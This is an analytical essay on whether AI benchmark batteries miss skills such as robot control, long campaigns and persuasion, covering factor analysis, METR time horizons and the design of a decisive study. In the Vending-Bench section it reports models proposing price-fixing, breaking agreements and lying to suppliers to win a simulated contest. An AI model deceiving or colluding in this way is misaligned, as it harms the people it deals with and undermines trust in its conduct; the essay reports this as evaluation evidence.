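Training separate copies of a model for different tasks also creates a problem for the score matrix. If a company trains one copy to turn keys and another to fold laundry, the two scores describe different models, and putting them in one row would make the model look more versatile than it is. Giving each copy its own row would leave only one score per row. The household challenges are therefore poorly suited to a factor analysis, even one restricted to robots. Some models are exceptions, such as Physical Intelligence's, which can fold laundry and tidy up in homes they have not seen before.

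### Transfer or separate training

The case for transfer is that general language models keep getting better at robot control. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results on Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

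Berman and colleagues' results suggest one way general ability could help. On simple control problems, most older and newer Claude models did about equally well on the first try. The newer ones did better on later tries because they were better at changing their approach after a failure. That skill is just as useful in debugging software, so it could raise robot and coding scores together.

The argument for a separate dimension used to be based on fine motor control, where general models were clearly weak. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. In RoboColiseum, all four language models were better than the dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but one robot model, Paimon, outperformed them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

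Those results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, and the gap has narrowed quickly. Playground now ranks two language models above every dedicated robot model. Its precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds rose 21-fold over the next three months. The leaders are still slow and expensive. On one real-robot benchmark, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

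However, rapid progress by general models doesn't resolve the question, because the result of a factor analysis depends on which models improve. In Playground's rating, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival on the same robot benchmark by ten.

| Upgrade | Artificial Analysis text index | Average coding percentile | Gain in robot rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 50 to 60 | 64 to 84 | 70 points |
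| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 57 to 62 | 79 to 86 | 317 points |

The upgrade that gained half as much on the text index gained more than four times as much on robots. Percentiles leave the best models little room to rise, which could make GPT-6.2 Astra's coding gain look too small. That can't explain the whole difference, because Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same coding percentile as Astra, yet its robot rating is close to Playground's prediction from coding scores. Astra's rating is 382 points higher than predicted, which corresponds to about nine times the predicted odds, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher than predicted. These gaps hardly change when Playground also controls for the text index.

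The correlation of 0.81 seems to come largely from the wide range of models. Among the few strongest models, robot control varies considerably in ways that text and coding scores don't predict.

Playground suggests that developers have trained their latest models specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If so, the jump is an example of the "contingent" world, where a skill improves because a developer has worked on it. But a skill that needs separate training wouldn't form a separate dimension if all developers trained for robots in proportion to their other efforts. At the moment only some developers apparently train for robots, and a factor analysis is most likely to find a separate dimension when training is uneven in this way.

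Another possibility is that the leading models have improved at spatial reasoning in general. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at building 3D models, such as a car transmission, before anyone showed it painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. On Artificial Analysis's test of building interactive 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, Claude Fable 5.2 second and GPT-6.2 Sol third, the same order as on the simulated humanoid. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held across many more, the missing dimension would be spatial, and an analyst could measure much of it without a robot.

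## Long campaigns

A long campaign is the pursuit of one goal, such as getting a law changed or building up a business, over weeks or months. Most robot tests last minutes. During a campaign, plans change, things go wrong and other people pursue their own goals. Whoever runs it has to remember what they have already tried and what they have promised to whom.

A task can be long without being a campaign. Translating a large program into another programming language might take an engineer a month, but the specification stays the same and nobody tries to stop the work.

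The best-known measure of the tasks AI can handle is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. Campaigns need that continuity too, but unlike METR's tasks, they are rarely self-contained, well specified and checkable by software.

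### How the time horizon works

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Skilled professionals attempt the task with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the public data on 228 tasks. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

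METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's strength and β sets how fast its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so log₂ t equals α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

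Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original tasks. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The model should succeed on 35% of four-hour tasks, 23% of eight-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

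### The newest figures

Models have become too capable for METR's earlier tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new set was nearly saturated. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

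METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates.

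The older tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The update adds some open-ended research tasks that require judgment, and models do worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

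Performance on real work is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal data, agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

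In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work by estimating METR-style horizons from models' ECI scores and comparing them with horizons on internal work, both at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but it would take a lot of impossible tasks to explain a gap this large.

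That gap is a concern for forecasters, but it doesn't show that real work forms a separate dimension. If every model's horizon on real work were exactly one thirty-third of its estimated horizon, the logarithms of the two would correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis could not distinguish them.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to existing benchmarks, estimating human times where nobody had measured them.

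| Domain | Best models' horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

Someone who knew only the software horizon would have greatly overestimated how well models could operate a computer, but would have been roughly right about how fast they were improving. Videos had no useful horizon to predict, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that also found that how long a task takes humans poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economic tasks.

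Computer use has improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of the computer-use benchmarks in METR's comparison. The model takes about 40 minutes per task, but this is its own working time, so it can't be read as a time horizon.

Even two sets of machine-learning tasks can give very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about six times METR's figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. Opus 4.6 has the longer horizon on both sets, as expected of a model released six months later.

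METR's comparison mostly measures progress over time. Its trend lines use only models that set a new record in their domain, so they don't show whether the current model that is best at mathematics is also best at operating a computer. The comparison also provides little evidence about long campaigns. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test.

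### Release dates and the correlation with other benchmarks

METR's data start in 2019, and horizons doubled about every seven months from then until 2025, or roughly 11 times in six and a half years. As Epoch AI warned about its own correlations, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the horizons of models released at the same time have a standard deviation of one doubling. Scores on a second benchmark follow the same upward trend with the same spread, but the two measures are uncorrelated among models of the same date. If release dates are spread evenly over the whole period, the trend of 11 doublings contributes a variance of 11²/12, or about 10, and differences among models of the same date contribute 1. The correlation is then 10/11, or about 0.91. With models from a single year,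 it would be only 0.20.

So a correlation of 0.9 between time horizon and a general index is compatible with no relationship among the models someone might be choosing between. Testing for one would require measuring the correlation among perhaps 20 models released within the same few months, and the available comparisons are much smaller.

tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, noted that METR's horizon for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 39 minutes, when o3 and Claude Opus 4, from the same few months of 2025, had horizons of 90 and 80 minutes. This surprised the commenter, who thought Gemini very good otherwise, although it had never done especially well on a standard software benchmark. One model's poor result proves little, but it fits the idea that METR's horizon partly measures software skill.

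Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds a similar split among newer models. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. If horizon tasks are mostly software, the software index should predict the order of two models this close on those tasks better than the general index does.

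Measurement error is a bigger obstacle. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If the true horizons of models from one period had a standard deviation of one doubling, estimates that noisy would have a reliability of about 0.5. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because all the models attempt the same tasks, so some of the error affects them equally. Still, *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and METR's original set had just 14 tasks in that range.

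ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28–47%. That change moves all the models in the same direction, but others don't. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The long-run trend is therefore much better established than the differences between current models, which a factor analysis of those models depends on.

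An analyst who adds time horizons to a score matrix should also consider which units to use. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Using the strength parameter α from their fitted model instead of the horizon would avoid exaggerating the differences between models with horizons in the two-to-30-minute range.

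### Small errors over many steps

A campaign's length could affect a factor analysis even if longer campaigns required no new skill, because small differences in per-step reliability compound over many steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability qⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
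|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A single-step test would need many hundreds of questions to distinguish the models in the last two rows, but over 100 steps their success rates differ by more than 50 percentage points.

The models are in the same order in every column, so length alone doesn't create a new dimension. But when all the models score 98% or more on a short test, much of their ranking is due to chance, which can weaken the test's correlation with longer ones. Because of this attenuation, an analyst might mistake endurance for a distinct ability.

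The steps of real work aren't independent, mainly because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose two models each make an error on 1% of steps. One repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm, and the other repairs half. Over 100 steps, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 61%. A test that scored only first attempts would give them equal scores. Repairing errors could be a separate skill, which short tests have little chance to measure.

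METR's data don't fit the simple formula either. With a constant risk of failure per minute, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 6% of eight-hour tasks. The logistic curve in the earlier example gives 23%. METR mentions Toby Ord's argument for a constant risk. A constant risk would follow if the chance of completing a task were the product of the chances of completing each step.

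Error repair could explain why success falls more slowly than the formula predicts, but so could differences between tasks. If a model can do some eight-hour tasks easily and others not at all, its average success rate will be higher than predicted even if it never repairs an error. Repeated runs give good evidence of such differences. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates the standard curve predicts. Failure often seems to occur because a task needs something the model can't do, rather than because of a chance error.

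Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. An agent that writes a false statement in its notes may rely on it for weeks. How often it recovers depends on feedback. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, but a lobbyist who offends a politician may not find out until the vote. The skills at fixing mistakes that models learned from software may therefore help less in a political campaign, where evidence of a mistake comes late or not at all.

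### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, comes closer to a campaign. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a model running a simulated vending-machine business for a year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and customers want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than fits in the model's context window, so it has to use notes and reminders.

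The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so it rewards recovering from mistakes. If each message carried an independent 0.1% risk of ruining the business, only about 5% of runs would survive 3,000 messages. A model that reliably finishes with a profit must either make almost no mistakes that could ruin the business or be good at repairing them.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs reported a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus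 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

The balance therefore reflects willingness to deceive as well as business skill. An equally capable model whose developer had trained it to keep its promises might have earned less. If the score loaded weakly on the general factor, the reason might be developers' different choices about honesty rather than a separate planning ability. An analyst could check this by recording broken agreements in a separate column.

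With only three models, even a perfect match between this contest and a general index could easily be chance. The single-player version is more promising because the score doesn't depend on which rivals take part. Epoch AI collects those scores from the public leaderboard, and an analyst could compare them with the ECI among models released within a few months of one another. The test would still cover only one business with one fixed measure of success, whereas a real campaign often requires someone to decide halfway through that the original aim was a mistake.

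### AI Village

In AI Village, models work on the real internet rather than in a fixed simulation. AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four models, each with its own computer, and put them all in a group chat. The models' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. They had to agree on a charity, divide up the work and deal with real websites, and they raised about $2,000 over several weeks.

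This is much more like a campaign than a coding task is, but it yields little that fits in a score matrix. The money was a joint result, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit among the models. Viewers could also join the chat and affect what happened. A model that joins later works in a different group, often on a different goal, so its results aren't comparable with those of the first four.

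To get a column of scores, the organisers would have to run many villages with the same goal and supporting models, changing only the model under test. They would also have to repeat each run several times, since a single generous donor could decide the result. Even then, the public would change between runs, because people who had already given to one AI fundraiser might ignore the next.

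## Test batteries designed for coverage

Running an AI fundraising village dozens of times would still add only one test, and so one column, to a score matrix. A battery with good coverage needs a method for choosing all its tests. Researchers can fix a list of abilities in advance and find tests for each one. They can also add unusual tests to an ordinary battery and check whether they load on the general factor.

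### ADeLe: a list fixed in advance

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", is the most developed fixed list. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose its 18 scales before looking at any model's scores, whereas Maimon and colleagues named their eight skills only after the calculation. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, and "mind modelling and social cognition" (working out what others believe, want and feel). Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

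Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. For example, suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look might be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

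To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate against the questions' level on the scale and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the questions selected for that scale correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest of these questions would push its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

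Unlike a factor score, this number doesn't depend on which other models took the test. An ability profile can also separately report a skill that few tests measure. In the earlier example with 11 written tests and one negotiation test, negotiation contributed almost nothing to the first component. A profile would report it separately if the list had a scale for it and the battery had enough questions on it.

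Having 18 scales doesn't guarantee 18 dimensions, however. If all models ranked in the same order on every scale, a single factor would still describe the differences between them. Zhou and colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations between the scales, but they calculated these across questions, not across models. They profiled only 15 models, from three families, which is too few for a factor analysis of 18 abilities.

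### How well the ratings predict success

A fixed list is more convincing if it predicts results on new tests. The predictions described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5, averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.81 for unseen tasks. The average fell to 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, which is the closest of the three tests to predicting an untested skill. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was among the harder ones to predict, at 0.71. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions averaged 0.69.

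Some of this success has little to do with abilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) made predictions from only three features: how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess. These predictions scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, slightly better than predictions from a single overall difficulty rating (0.73). On benchmarks left out of training, they scored only 0.64, while predictions from the other 16 ratings alone scored 0.73. The ratings of ability and knowledge therefore account for most of the predictive power that carries over to a new benchmark.

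That is good evidence for extrapolating between text benchmarks, but ADeLe's questions have the familiar gaps. Zhou and colleagues took most of them from benchmarks in 2024 AI conference proceedings, and only about 300 of the 16,108 questions were usable for measuring mind modelling. Models trained to reason at length did better on that scale as well as on logic, which suggests that social reasoning in text would load on a general factor. But false-belief questions, such as where Sally will look for her marble, don't test whether a model can change someone's mind.

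### Lists based on human abilities and expert judgment

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, which include reasoning, working memory and auditory processing, are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, and each contributes 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither had any appreciable ability to store new long-term memories, a gap that an exam-based battery would miss.

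The list leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that they dropped from the human taxonomy. This choice is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it entirely excludes one of the four omitted skills. Both lists cover the other three only slightly better.

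| Omitted skill | Nearest match in ADeLe | Nearest match in Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Verbal expression and mind modelling, with no live listener | Writing (3%) and theory of mind (2%), with no live listener |
| Lie detection | Mind modelling | Theory of mind (2%) |
| Physical manipulation | Reasoning about space and objects, in text | Visual reasoning (2%) |
| Long campaigns | The time a question takes | Planning (1%) and long-term memory storage (10%) |

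One sample question does concern influence, asking for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but it tests how fluently a model produces ideas, not whether they would work.

The weights also matter, because a model could fail every test of theory of mind and planning and still score 97%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory can earn points for speed, although it's doubtful whether anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise criticises the average for letting strength in one domain hide a lack of ability in another. A factor analysis of the separate tests would avoid the fixed weights, but the number of tests per domain would have a similar effect.

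Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, from March 2026, uses a different taxonomy. The ADeLe Team considers it better grounded than Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but objects that it has no general scales for rating what each task demands. Without such scales, researchers can use a list of abilities to decide what to test, but they have no direct way to predict which new tasks a model will manage.

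In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released AI capability indicators that come closest to covering the missing skills, since they include social and robotic scales. However, as the ADeLe Team points out, experts assign the levels instead of calculating them from test results. This lets the OECD rate skills that no benchmark measures, but it makes the ratings risky to use in a factor analysis. An expert who knows that a model is very good at mathematics may also rate its social skills generously, and the correlation between the two ratings would then partly reflect the expert's bias.

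### Who chooses the list?

The main objection to a list made in advance is that it only moves the choice of tests from leaderboard operators to the list's authors. Lists disagree, for example, about working memory and processing speed, which Zhou and colleagues leave out as uninformative about AI and Hendrycks and colleagues give a fifth of the total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that even when a list is based on an established human theory, the list's authors still decide how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the domains and treat images and sound.

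The human theory may also have a coverage bias. Psychologists derived it largely from factor analyses of human cognitive tests, and a skill they rarely tested had little chance of becoming a factor. An AI test battery based on their taxonomy would then have the same gaps.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of dimensions matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict results. The *Nature* supplement casts doubt on this, since two rival taxonomies scored only 0.66 on familiar tasks, against ADeLe's 0.84, although they were also much less detailed. The bigger problem is that an ability can only help predict results if the questions require it. Mind modelling, the social scale, was the least useful of the 19 features for predicting success, so anyone who shortened the list on that basis would drop it first. Zhou and colleagues warn against dropping it because their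 benchmarks contain so little that depends on it.

A published list of abilities still has an advantage over a leaderboard, because readers can see an empty category and complain about it. To use this advantage, the authors would need to name each ability and set a minimum number of tests for it.

### Adding unusual tests to an ordinary battery

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* starts with an ordinary factor analysis, then looks beyond the benchmarks used in it. The analysis covers 156 models and ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following, long documents and tool use. A single factor explains 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Such uniformly high loadings could come from either a very general ability or ten rather similar tests.

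The researchers then adapted three psychological tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition and gave it to ten models. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In a spatial working memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes that earlier moves have ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Each test has text and image versions.

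Models' average scores on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, the original ten plus a visual one. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The new tests as a group therefore seem to overlap a good deal with the old ones. But the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with the standard average at only 0.09, which can't be seen from the overall correlation.

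Noise does not explain the 0.09 well. The models scored between 10% and 49% on the 140 image puzzles, where guessing gives 12.5% and people average 81%. The chance selection of puzzles would account for only about 7% of the variance between models. That implies a reliability of around 0.93, so attenuation should be slight. The ranking is unusual, with Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, first at 49% and GPT-5 at 28%.

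The small number of models is a more serious problem. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial. The set-up also varied between models, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning for two of them on this test after it used up their output limits.

It is also unclear whether the image puzzles measure abstract reasoning that the usual benchmarks miss or only how well a model reads pictures. The other tests favour the second explanation. On the hard version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People showed no such weakness, and found the text version of Raven's matrices harder than the pictures. The image puzzles did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles, which supports the first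 explanation. But that figure comes from six models, and it drops to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six on both tests.

The study didn't add the new tests to the factor analysis, so it reports their correlations with an average score but no loadings. A complete table that included the new tests would have covered ten models instead of 156. Some versions of the tests would have contributed little anyway, such as the easy text version of the box search, on which nine of the ten models had perfect scores.

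Adapting a test can also remove the new element it was meant to add to the battery. The models saw a full record of their previous moves, so the box search no longer required them to remember anything. When people got the same record, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98. A benchmark for long campaigns that supplied complete notes would have the same problem.

### Designing a decisive study

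NeuroCognition's tests don't involve a human listener, a robot or a long project, but the same approach could work for the omitted skills with more models and more tests of each. To study persuasion, for example, researchers would need at least three tests that differ in topic and method, such as a political conversation, a quiz in which the model argues for one answer, and a negotiation over a price. They would run every model on all of these tests and a set of ordinary benchmarks under the same conditions.

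They could measure reliability without recruiting more participants. For each model, they would split the participants at random into two groups, calculate a persuasion score from each group, and correlate the two sets of scores across models. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the full test.

Controls for size and release date are just as important. Ideally, all the models would be released within a few months of one another, and the researchers would know roughly how much computing power each developer used in training. They could then remove the part of each score that size and date predict, and see whether the general factor still predicts which models persuade better.

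Finally, they would publish a predicted persuasion score for each model before any testing, because it is too easy to explain any result afterwards. They would publish a simpler prediction, based only on size and date, alongside it. A different team should choose the persuasion tests, since a test that rewards producing many facts will probably load higher than one that rewards building trust.

### How many models would it take?

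Participants are a matter of money, but the number of suitable models is a harder limit. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n models, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.5 and 20 models, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.243. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.074 to 1.024. Converted back into correlations, that is a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77.

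| Models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 20 models, a moderate correlation is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one. Controlling for size and date widens the interval slightly, to between 0.04 and 0.78, as if there were two fewer models. Correcting for noise widens it much more. If the persuasion score has a reliability of 0.7 and the general score 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.63, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.97 even if both reliabilities are exactly right.

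More participants would reduce the noise in each model's score but wouldn't add rows to the table. At the earlier hypothetical price of $3,000 per test per model, three persuasion tests would cost $180,000 for 20 models and $900,000 for 100. A large developer or a government could afford that, but finding 100 models of similar size and date that aren't modified copies of one another would be much harder.

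Researchers could get around this problem by repeating the study. If they tested five groups of 20 models, each group from a different period, then calculated the correlation within each group and pooled the five results, the interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.64. Pooling assumes that the relationship stays the same, but it could change if developers started training their models to persuade halfway through.

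### What each result would imply

A correlation r is easier to interpret as a probability. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then of two models of similar size and age, the one with the higher general score has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of also being the better persuader.

| Correlation after controls and correction | Shared variance | Chance that the model with the higher general score persuades better |
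|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |

A correlation around 0.8 would weaken the coverage objection, at least for persuasion. It would mean that the ordinary benchmarks had captured most of what distinguishes good persuaders from bad ones, and that earlier analyses lost little by leaving persuasion out. It still wouldn't show whether the cause is one underlying ability or developers' budgets, because model size and release date are imperfect measures of spending.

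If the correlation were around 0.5, both sides would be partly right. A general factor would extend beyond written tests, but about three-quarters of the variance in persuasion would lie outside it. If the three persuasion tests also correlated with one another more strongly than the general factor could explain, that would support a second factor that existing batteries miss. Anyone worried about a persuasive model would need to test persuasion directly, because using general scores to choose the more persuasive of two models would give the wrong answer about one time in three.

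A correlation near zero would be the hardest result to interpret. If the three persuasion tests agreed closely with one another, persuasion would be a separate dimension, and the dominant factor in published analyses would appear general partly because those analyses lacked such tests. If each test were reliable but the three disagreed, "persuasion" would be a label for several different skills, and adding any one of the tests to a battery would provide little information about the other skills. If the models all persuaded about equally well, the correlation would be uninformative however many people took part.
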